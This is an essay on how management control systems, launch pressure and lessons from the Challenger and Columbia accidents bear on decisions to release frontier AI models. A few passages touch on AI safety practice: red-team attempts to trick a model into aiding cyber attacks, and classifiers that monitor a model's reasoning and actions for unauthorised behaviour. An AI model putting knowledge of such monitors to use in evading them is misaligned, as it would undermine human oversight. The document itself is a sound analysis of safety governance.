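# Management control systems and safety in AI release decisions

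## What is a management control system, and how does it bear on releasing an AI model?

A management control system is the formal, information-based routines and procedures managers use to maintain or change what an organisation does. It includes budgets, sales targets, codes of conduct, project reviews and bonus schemes. The term comes from accounting and business research. *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems* (Simons, 1991) defines it in nearly these words, and Simons went on to build a theory around it that scholars still use.

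Like other large companies, AI developers have control systems, and some of these routines affect the release decision, which is the choice of whether to make a new model available outside the company, how widely, and with which safeguards. Rivals, customers and investors usually push the company to release by a given date (launch pressure), while the staff who test the model for dangers may still have doubts about it. How the company handles those doubts depends on people's courage and judgement, but also on routine matters such as which numbers reach the chief executive, who attends the release meeting, and whose bonus depends on the launch.

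Scholars differ on how much to count as management control. *Management control for innovation* (Akroyd, Barros and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a broad usage that covers nearly everything managers do with an organisation's resources, and narrower ones that cover only the devices managers use to steer behaviour. Simons's definition is on the narrow side because it covers only formal routines that use information. By this definition, a company has a control system if it requires a director to hear engineers' worries every week with the test data at hand. An engineer mentioning a worry to the director in the corridor would not count.

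### Four levers for managers who cannot watch everything

Simons's (1995) *Harvard Business Review* article, *Control in an Age of Empowerment*, starts from the problem that senior managers cannot watch every decision. The older solution was to tell people exactly how to do their work and then monitor them. Simons thought this still made sense on an assembly line, in a casino or at a nuclear power plant. He thought it failed in a business that depends on its staff's initiative, because managers do not have the time and detailed instructions discourage invention. He also thought it unrealistic to hire good people, align their incentives and hope for the best.

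An AI developer falls between these cases. It depends on researchers who try things nobody has told them to try, yet some of its products are hazardous enough to need controls closer to the power plant's. The executive who approves a release also sees only the outcome of many small choices by other people, such as how many attempts a tester gave the model at a task, or which odd result an engineer judged not worth reporting.

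Simons divided control into four kinds, which he called levers, and matched each to an obstacle that keeps people from doing good work.

A *belief system* is a statement of values and purpose that guides what staff look for and care about. It addresses uncertainty about the organisation's purpose. At the health care company Johnson & Johnson, senior managers met subordinates regularly to review the company's credo, which sets out its responsibilities to customers, employees, communities and stockholders. Simons credited the credo with guiding the search for solutions in the Tylenol crisis, which began in 1982 when someone poisoned capsules of the company's painkiller. He said a belief system works only if employees can see from senior managers' actions that the values are real, and that employees become cynical if they suspect a passing fad.

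A *boundary system* sets limits on what staff may do, with consequences for anyone who crosses them. The obstacle it addresses is pressure or temptation. The limits tell people what not to do and leave the rest open, and Simons compared them to the brakes of a racing car. One of his examples is General Electric, which in 1985 had to suspend its $4.5 billion business as a supplier to the US government. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, then issued a policy forbidding the improper cost allocations that had led to the suspension. Simons found that many companies write their codes of conduct only after a scandal or an internal investigation.

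*Diagnostic control* means measuring results against a preset standard so that managers only need to attend to deviations. It gives people clear targets where they would otherwise lack focus or resources, and it frees managers from constant monitoring. It can also create pressure to falsify the measurements. The retailer Nordstrom tracked its salespeople by sales per hour, and some employees claimed that supervisors pressed them to under-report their hours to raise the figure. Settling those claims cost the company more than $15 million. Simons also studied ten newly appointed chief executives, many of whom set demanding goals and raised the rewards and punishments attached to them. Several of their division managers responded by falsifying accounts.

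*Interactive control* is a reporting routine in which senior managers take part regularly and personally to debate data and assumptions. It is meant to draw out new ideas that people would otherwise hold back because they lack the opportunity to offer them or fear the risk. When new market-share figures arrived at Pepsico each week, 60 or 70 people worked on them because they expected senior managers to ask questions. In a weekly meeting, senior managers then challenged subordinates to explain what had changed and reviewed their plans for responding.

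### The same report, used in two ways

Simons listed four features that separate interactive from diagnostic control. Interactive control focuses on constantly changing information that top managers have identified as potentially strategic. The information is important enough that operating managers at every level must attend to it often. Superiors, subordinates and peers interpret it together, face to face. They continually debate the data, the assumptions behind them and the plans based on them.

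The same report can serve either purpose, depending mostly on what managers do with it. In his 1991 study of thirty businesses in the US health care products industry, Simons found that operating managers at Johnson & Johnson revised their profit plans intensively all year. In most of the other businesses, the annual budget stayed fixed once top managers had approved it. Staff groups then monitored results against the budget and reported exceptions to top managers. To tell the two uses apart, Simons asked top managers how much of their time each system took and checked their answers with their subordinates. He treated the two uses as ends of a continuum.

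In seventeen of the thirty businesses in that study, top managers used only one system interactively and managed the rest by exception, which hints at a limit on how many systems they can follow closely. If executives at an AI developer ration their attention in the same way, they may focus on reports about revenue, products or research instead of reports about dangerous capabilities. However, the study looked at how managers of health care businesses spent their time, and it does not show that their attention made any product safer.

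For the same reason, a list of a company's controls reveals little. A review of Simons's book *Levers of Control* in the magazine strategy+business noted that most companies already use all four levers and warned managers against treating the theory as a checklist.

### From training to release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that develops them usually has a *safety team*, the staff whose job is to assess and reduce a model's risks, whatever the company calls them. It may also have a *safety framework*, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Around the time it releases a model, it typically publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

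OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough for readers to trace a model's path through these arrangements. In December 2023 it formed a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group under its first safety framework, according to the policy database entry AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. These are the company's own accounts, so they are good evidence of the steps it intends to take but weaker evidence of how people behave while taking them.

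Controls can apply during training, before a model is finished. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development, which are a form of boundary. OpenAI set such a boundary in the summer of 2026, when it held back large training runs for future versions of its model Astra until the training environment met new security requirements, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

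Diagnostic control happens mainly through tests. OpenAI runs a set of evaluations and decides in advance which results would indicate that a model may have reached a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The company treats the results of any single round as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more.

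A score can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that exploit known software flaws. OpenAI's staff were concerned that the model might have already seen the test material in training, a problem known as contamination. They built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. From all of this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold it calls Critical for cyber attack. A preset standard would not have prompted the further testing, which happened because staff doubted a perfect score.

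The developer then builds and tests safeguards. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Managers can compare this refusal rate with a target too, but how useful it is depends on whether OpenAI's testers were as ingenious as outside attackers will be.

At the review stage, reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. This stage offers the best opportunity for interactive control, but only if the leaders themselves return to the evidence repeatedly and argue about it with the people who produced it. If they read a one-page recommendation in launch week and look further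 only when it is negative, they are using the review diagnostically.

A boundary also applies to the release decision. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold still takes what the company calls a "holistic judgment" of the available evidence, and a belief system can influence the answer where no rule settles a question. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undo that justification, so later reviewers can check its reasoning.

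A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then widen access. It promised fuller test results in the system card at launch and published a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September, the day it released the model.

With Astra, OpenAI also deployed classifiers, programs that monitor the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop any they detect. This is diagnostic control without a manager's involvement. Executives can still use the classifiers' detections and reports of misuse as evidence of what the tests missed, in time for the next model.

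The belief lever matters at any stage of a release where someone has discretion, for example when a tester finds something odd late on a Friday and has to decide whether to raise it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is six weeks from a launch date. Every Monday the safety team circulates a table that lists, for each dangerous ability, the share of test tasks the model solved and the limit for that share. For helping a novice make a biological weapon, the model solved 20% of the tasks, and the limit is 50%.

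At first the executives use the table diagnostically. An assistant looks for rows above the limit, finds none and reports that there are no breaches. The executives read no further, because a diagnostic control is meant to spare them the reading, and they leave the launch plan unchanged.

Suppose the same table goes to a meeting between the chief executive and the testers. She asks how many attempts the model had at each task, and a tester says one. A determined person would try more than once. If the model had an independent 20% chance of solving every task at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If instead it always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest, its score after ten attempts would still be 20%. Nobody has run the test with repeated attempts, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two, above or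 below the limit.

A product manager objects that ten attempts help only a user who can recognise the right answer. Another tester points out that the tasks are all written questions, whereas a novice would also have to carry out the laboratory work, so the table may be weak evidence that the real danger is either high or low. The meeting ends with a ten-attempt test due by Friday, a request to outside biologists, and a launch date that now depends on what they find.

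The chief executive's question applies well beyond this case. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on OpenAI's 2023 framework, argues that no testers, however skilled, can draw out everything that internet users will draw out after release, and that developers should set their thresholds accordingly.

Debate does not always favour caution, though. Executives who want to launch could use the Tuesday meeting to challenge only the results that weigh against it. Testers could also come to dread the meeting. Akroyd and colleagues cite earlier research in which tight monitoring and a focus on sanctions shifted people's attention from learning to protecting themselves. A fixed limit has the advantage that, if someone enforces it, nobody can argue it down on the day.

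### The levers applied to AI

Sentinella, Schnegg and Möller (2023), in *A Management Control oriented Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, applied Simons's levers to companies that work with AI. They compared existing governance frameworks and, between August and October 2019, interviewed ten employees at four large Swiss organisations: a telecommunications company, a transport company and two financial firms. All four were testing or using AI for tasks such as supporting pricing decisions and processing text. None was a frontier developer or faced a decision about releasing a general-purpose model to the public.

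The St. Gallen Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence has four layers. An organisation first identifies its stakeholders' ethical concerns and its own strategic goals. It then builds a management control system around them, assigns roles and responsibilities, and arranges regular audits and meetings so that the whole arrangement can change with circumstances.

The second layer contains the levers. Sentinella and colleagues classed one financial firm's view that AI should augment people, not replace them, as a belief. For boundaries, they proposed a table that matches levels of risk to restrictions on use. The diagnostic lever consisted of audits and performance indicators, such as the accuracy measures that one firm kept for each model. The interactive lever consisted of workshops and oversight committees.

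The interviews also revealed weaknesses that a frontier developer might share. Top managers often lacked technical knowledge, so they left technical decisions to the project teams. Two interviewees at one of the financial firms contradicted each other about whether the firm used any fully automated decisions. At the transport company, few employees attended the workshops on its use of AI. Such workshops would hardly count as interactive control by Simons's definition, because no senior manager has to attend and nobody has to contest the data. The oversight committees come closer to meeting it. Sentinella and colleagues called their study exploratory and asked for further research to confirm the effects of such controls. They did not test whether organisations that adopt the framework make better decisions.

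No published study appears to have applied the four levers to a company that develops frontier models, so any match between the levers and the stages of a release is an interpretation, untested at such companies. Related research tends to concern firms that use AI. In *Management Control in the Age of AI*, for example, the University of Duisburg-Essen describes a programme on how controls help employees adapt to AI and how AI changes the controls.

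Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) include developers in the theory they present in *Taming artificial intelligence*. Its central idea is that reducing the risks of AI requires a proper alignment between the control people have and the outcomes they answer for. They add that AI systems that adapt on their own reduce the control of even the experts who create them. On this view, an executive who approves a release may have to answer for behaviour that nobody at the company can fully control.

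## Why do safety concerns lose force as a launch date approaches?

Safety concerns can lose force before a launch even when nobody decides to ignore them. Research on industrial accidents, two lost space shuttles and incentive pay describes four ways this can happen. None of it concerns AI developers, so whether it applies to them depends partly on how releasing software differs from launching a rocket.

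### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a general account of how safe practice erodes in competing companies. Rasmussen drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He described work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe.

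Written rules never settle every detail of a job, so people find their own ways of doing it and vary them from day to day. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. Two constant pressures push the variations in one direction. Managers press for lower costs, which moves work away from the limit of financial viability, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from the limit of manageable workload. Together, these pressures move work towards a third limit, that of safe operation.

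People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. If someone skips a precaution, the other layers still hold and nothing visible happens. How much one person can safely skip then depends on what people in other departments have already skipped. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Passenger managers had accepted too many people, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and operations managers had put crews under time pressure. Each group was saving money or time in its own work, and none could see the whole system. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final error would only have delayed the accident until another error triggered it.

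His model describes slow drift, so applying it to a single launch is an extrapolation. A fixed date plausibly strengthens both pressures, since managers can calculate the cost of each day of delay and staff have less time for the remaining work. At an AI developer, testers might skip a repeat run because they expect the safeguards to catch whatever they miss, while the engineers who build the safeguards might trim their own checks because the test results looked clean. Either cut would be reasonable if the other group had done all of its work.

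Rasmussen cited accidents as evidence for the model, including the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Accident cases can show that drift happens, but not how many companies felt the same pressures and stayed within safe limits. He also held that researchers must study risk control separately for each type of hazard, so by his own standard the model is only a starting point for AI.

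He was doubtful about two common remedies. If a company adds a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while the company keeps them going. He put more hope in identifying the limits of safe operation explicitly and making them visible to the people doing the work. This is hard for a frontier model because those limits may be unknown.

### How a known fault became acceptable

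The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known about damage to these seals for years. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

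The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation. She told the magazine Astronomy that NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure, so her account is not one of rule-breaking.

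The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to accept erosion of the shuttle's O-rings. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode them, so the first case violated the design specification. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and let the shuttle fly with a temporary fix or none. That decision set a precedent, and when erosion recurred, engineers no longer saw it as a sign of danger because the joint was behaving as their analysis predicted. Each shuttle that returned with worse damage widened the range of damage NASA had experienced, which engineers and managers treated as a safety margin.

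The mistake in the last step is partly statistical. Challenger's final flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. If every flight had carried an independent 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 flights without one would have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. Those 24 flights were therefore weak evidence that the risk was low, although they would have looked like a solid record to anyone reviewing the next launch.

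Formal controls did not stop safety concerns from losing force. In July 1985, after gas had eroded a secondary O-ring, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights, which in Simons's terms is a boundary. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. It thought they would very probably have refused to launch if they had known all the facts.

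The Commission's finding and Vaughan's imply different remedies. If the main problem was that middle managers did not pass information up, as the Commission found, a better reporting line to the top would have helped. It would have helped less if, as Vaughan argues, the people closest to the joint had come to regard the damage as acceptable, because they would have passed that judgement up with the data. Testimony from Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, supports the Commission's account. He said he had chosen not to tell the next level of management about Thiokol's worries on the night before launch. The later loss of the shuttle Columbia, however, supports Vaughan's account.

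Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The agency had a formal label, "in-family", for faults within its previous experience. Staff circulated video of the strike widely the next day, and the news went beyond middle managers, but managers still interpreted the strike through the old classification.

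According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents. The chapter therefore does not independently confirm her theory, although the Board adopted it as its own and supported it with NASA's documents.

Schedule pressure did not override every concern at NASA. When engineers found faulty wiring, or cracks in a part whose failure would plainly destroy a shuttle, NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months. But after a large piece of foam struck part of a booster in October 2002, managers set the deadline for a fix after the next flight and later postponed it until after Columbia's. Whether a problem could delay the schedule depended on how NASA had classified it. At an AI developer, the comparable classification might happen when staff first label an odd test result a known issue, perhaps many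 months before anyone discusses a launch date.

### Who has to prove what

Challenger's launch had already been postponed five times by the evening of 27 January 1986, according to *40 years after Challenger* (The Public's Radio). Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, and the company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thirty-four people in three places discussed the advice by telephone. NASA's Mulloy challenged it and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which only the managers voted. They then returned to the call and withdrew the advice, and nobody spoke when a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

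The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this exchange as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but that night managers asked them to show that it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol could say that the cold was outside the conditions in which the seals had worked before, but he had no data to quantify the danger.

In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and hot gas got past one O-ring and reached the next. Engineers realised then that they needed to test how cold affected the seals, but the tests stayed a low priority because NASA already classed this kind of erosion as tolerable and thought such cold unlikely to return. A year later, the lack of test results weakened the case of those who wanted to delay the Challenger launch.

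Seventeen years later, engineers studying the foam strike on Columbia asked three times for images of the wing in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images but not how to do so. They also asked the engineers to prove that the strike threatened the flight, which the engineers could not do without the images. The engineers said their damage analysis was incomplete, but a manager who thought it was rigorous condensed it into a short verbal briefing for senior managers that left out the engineers' reservations.

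When there is little evidence, the side that has to prove its case tends to lose. Evidence is more likely to be lacking near a deadline because there is less time to run the tests that would settle the question. A concern that would justify two weeks of testing in March can therefore be overruled in May, even though nobody has answered it.

One reasonable objection to putting the whole burden of proof on those who want to launch is that nobody can prove a shuttle or an AI model completely safe, so nothing would ever launch if any unquantified doubt were enough to stop it. In hindsight, people also pick out the doubts that turned out to be right. The Board accepted some of this. It rejected the comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette, because NASA's staff had not believed they were gambling with lives.

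Its narrower complaint was that managers demanded numbers from the engineers while leaving their own assumptions unchallenged. They also gave no weight to the fact that both situations lay outside previous experience, which the engineers could show without numbers. One could turn this into a rule that the burden of proof returns to those who want to launch whenever conditions fall outside the tested range. The rule would be harder to apply to frontier models, since nearly every new one falls outside the tested range in some respect. A developer would have to say in advance which departures count.

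NASA's safety staff could have insisted on the usual standard, but budget cuts had reduced their numbers and they depended on the programme they were supposed to check. The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority.

### What gets counted

A company can count the days until a launch and the revenue that follows, but rarely the harms that a safety check prevented, because they did not happen. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how this difference in measurability affects people who have more than one task. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers.

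A simplified version of their model shows how the effect works. Suppose an engineer puts effort e₁ into launch work and e₂ into safety work. Each unit of launch work brings a reward b₁, and each unit of safety work brings b₂. The effort costs the engineer

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

where k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much harder each kind of work becomes when the engineer does more of the other. The engineer chooses the efforts that make total reward minus cost as large as possible. At that point, a little more of either kind of work costs exactly what it earns:

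b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Solving the two equations gives the amount of safety work:

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

The reward for launch work (b₁) has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort, so raising it reduces safety effort. Take k = 0.5 and a reward for safety work (b₂) of 0.6. When b₁ is 1.0, safety effort is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.75, or about 0.13. When b₁ rises to 1.2, safety effort falls to zero, even though the company has not cut the reward for safety work or told anyone to stop doing it. To restore the original effort, the company would have to raise b₂ from 0.6 to 0.7.

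These numbers and the cost formula are illustrative. Holmstrom and Milgrom stated the general condition that the reward for each task equals the cost of a little more effort on it, and nobody has estimated k for engineers at an AI developer. If k is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, so a higher reward for launching increases safety effort. That could happen when launch work and safety work use the same logging software. A positive k seems more likely in the last weeks before a launch, when the two kinds of work compete for the same hours.

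Raising b₂ is difficult because the company would need a measure of good safety work. Much of b₂ probably consists of conscience, professional pride and colleagues' respect, which do not necessarily grow as the launch approaches. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that if an important task cannot be measured, the best contract may pay a fixed wage, with no bonus for the task that can be measured. In their example, a builder renovating a house receives a bonus only for finishing on time, and so puts no effort into care and attention to detail. Without the bonus, the builder is willing to divide time between speed and care as the owner asks. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra reward.

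They also recommended giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A separate safety team fits that design, but the problem remains for the executive who weighs the team's findings against the launch date, because that person is still responsible for both kinds of task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited some evidence that fits the theory, including research showing that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. They also pointed to fast-food chains, where franchise holders keep at least 90% of extra sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. Neither case involves safety, so the evidence supports the general point about measurement more than any prediction about AI releases.

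In the model, people neglect what they are not paid for. People may also falsify the numbers. Simons warned that diagnostic controls "create pressures that can lead to control failures", particularly when managers set difficult targets and leave staff to meet them however they can. In his study of new chief executives, one retail company lost heavily after planning its stock and price cuts using falsified accounts. The companies fired the division managers responsible for such accounts, but only after the damage had occurred. Simons wrote the article for practising managers and gave no exact count of the managers involved, so it is better evidence that the danger exists than of how common it is.

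Companies can make this worse by cutting the staff who check the figures. Simons reported that the big accounting firms had seen errors and fraud rise as companies shrank and spent less on internal controls. At an AI developer, a tester under pressure might similarly report the more convenient of two defensible results, and executives might then use it to set the launch date, staffing and safeguards.

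### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies. He developed this view, which became known as normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a system's parts interact in complex ways, he reasoned, nobody can foresee every combination of failures. If the parts are also tightly coupled, a failure spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Backup devices may not help, because they add complexity.

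Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues took the opposite view. They studied "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had few accidents despite serious hazards. They attributed this record to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. Karl Weick and colleagues later added a preoccupation with failure and deference to the people with the most experience. If they are right, a company that develops these qualities could keep giving weight to safety concerns under launch pressure.

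Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, found faults in both positions. Perrow's ranking of industries does not match their safety records. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous combinations of complexity and coupling, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He ranked manufacturing as much safer, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. His opponents admired organisations that were less tightly coupled than they had assumed. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The studies of aircraft carriers took place in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a landing.

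Leveson and colleagues concluded that risk depends on how engineers design a particular system, including how much slack they leave in it. They agreed with Perrow that backups have limits. The people who decided to launch Challenger relied on the second O-ring to hold if the first one failed, but the first one's failure caused the second to fail too.

Deadlines also use up slack. Loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledged, and the cost pressure Rasmussen described works against them. The peacetime studies do not show how well the crews' good habits would have held up without room to delay, and a company racing a rival to release a model may have little of it. Frontier developers also lack the stable processes that La Porte and Roberts observed. Neither theory gives a developer grounds to assume that an accident is certain, or that a good safety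 culture will prevent one. However, a developer can decide how much time to leave between finding a problem and having to act on it.

### Can a developer take a model back?

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with the shuttle is that a developer running a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release, replace it with an earlier version or restrict what it does, whereas nobody can recall a rocket after lift-off. The developer can also start with a small group of users, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. *Iterative deployment* means releasing models in stages like this and using what happens at each stage to improve the safeguards for the next.

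Defenders of gradual release can make a good case. Tests before release miss faults, and ordinary users will try things no tester thought of. If a fault appears only in use, it is better to find it with a thousand users than with a hundred million. Gradual release also gives others, such as people who defend computer networks, time to adapt to each improvement. A company that held back every model until it was certain might later release a much more capable one into a world with no experience of its predecessors. On this view, launch pressure is less harmful than it was at NASA because a mistaken release does less damage.

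The argument depends on being able to reverse the release, and sometimes a developer cannot. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief steals them, withdrawing the official version does not remove the copies. Withdrawal also cannot undo some harms, such as a completed cyberattack or someone having learned how to produce a pathogen. Rasmussen made the related point that safety in industrial systems depends on how well people can recover after crossing the safe limit, as well as on how far they usually stay from it.

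Rare dangers can also go undetected in small release stages. Suppose one user in 10,000 would do serious harm with a model, and the developer first tries it with 1,000 users chosen at random. The chance that none of them causes harm is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the developer then opens the model to ten million people, about a thousand of them should be expected to cause serious harm. In practice, the first users are often trusted testers, who differ from attackers, so a trial without harm is even weaker evidence of safety. The developer may also fail to notice harm that happens elsewhere, months later.

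NASA learned the wrong lesson from its shuttle flights. It had data from every flight and examined the damage each time, but it became more confident as the damage grew worse. Uneventful releases could make an AI developer overconfident in the same way, especially since each new model differs from the one whose record looks reassuring. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once customers have built products on it. The people who want to withdraw it may then have to prove that it is dangerous, as the engineers had to do the night before Challenger flew.

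How far developers can rely on iterative deployment therefore depends on the danger. Staged release is a sound way to learn about harms such as insulting language or poor advice, which show up early and can be corrected. It is a poor substitute for testing before release when a single misuse could kill many people, or when the model's weights are about to become public.

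## What is known of launches that went ahead over safety concerns?

Companies rarely publish the objections their staff raised before a launch, so outsiders depend on researchers' interviews with staff and on journalists' and former employees' accounts of particular launches, mostly at OpenAI. The interviews mainly concern the ethics of ordinary AI products and contain little about the catastrophic dangers of frontier models. They are still a useful place to start, because the researchers asked many people similar questions and were not looking for a scandal.

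### What staff told researchers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on what companies call responsible AI, meaning efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. They included engineers, product managers, lawyers and policy staff, and 21 were in the United States. Eleven did this work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it without a team.

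Most of the interviewees said they had no measure of what their work achieved. Product teams with short timelines ignored long-term results, and time pressure pushed people towards goals that were quick and easy to measure. Some interviewees tried to express their work in figures the company already tracked, such as clicks or new users. Others argued that it was cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after. These accounts fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people neglect tasks nobody can measure, although interviews cannot show how much work was neglected.

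One data scientist had seen ethical problems but said that more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already moving toward deployment. A few companies had begun to review their systems routinely, and most interviewees wanted companies to require such a review before releasing a new feature.

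For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees described what happened when responsible AI work got in the way of a launch, and said that launch deadlines, performance metrics and frequent reorganisations were obstacles to the work.

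Product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness test or a new dataset would need. They tended to resist advice that would delay a launch, though they were seldom hostile. An interviewee whom the researchers call Sam said teams liked her suggestions but felt they had to get the product out. Senior leaders had set the dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer, Morgan, said sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it meant getting in the way of someone else's launch.

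Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it. By then changes were hard to make, and even sound objections looked like obstruction. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. Some conflicts over launch dates may therefore begin months earlier, when a manager schedules the review last.

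Some launches met no objection because nobody consulted the people who might have objected. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva said he had never needed the fairness team because his company reviewed launches against its own metrics. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch or after one, although academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

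Siva's launch reviews were diagnostic controls in Simons's sense, so a problem that no metric covered could pass through them. Staff who wanted such problems considered had to meet a demanding standard of proof. James, an intern at a company that earned money from users' attention, had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. As at NASA, people who wanted caution had to quantify a danger before anyone would act, but James's company lacked the data systems he needed to do that.

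Even product teams that were willing to help had trouble with metrics. Engineers who tried software for measuring fairness asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Other teams feared that changes made for ethical reasons would make their models less accurate. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, often heard this concern but did not find that accuracy fell in practice.

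Reorganisations did damage because the ethics staff had so little formal authority. They relied on persuading particular managers and engineers, whom a reorganisation could move elsewhere. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. An understanding with a helpful manager might not survive a change of boss, but a rule that every product needs a review before launch would. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project, and they usually approved of it.

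These studies probably give a fair picture of what kinds of obstacle exist, but not of how common they are. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees partly by asking earlier ones to suggest others, which tends to produce people who know and agree with each other. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and fewer than one in six took part. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and some may have had worse stories to tell. But the researchers had also told people they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites complaints. Interviewers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, similarly asked how pressures such as speed to market affect responsible development, which presupposes that they do.

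### Whether later research changes the picture

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025. It found that staff had become more aware of responsible AI and that companies had made the work more professional and routine, but that staff still often lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well. The lack of support that people described in 2019 persisted in 2025, even though many more companies had tools and guidelines.

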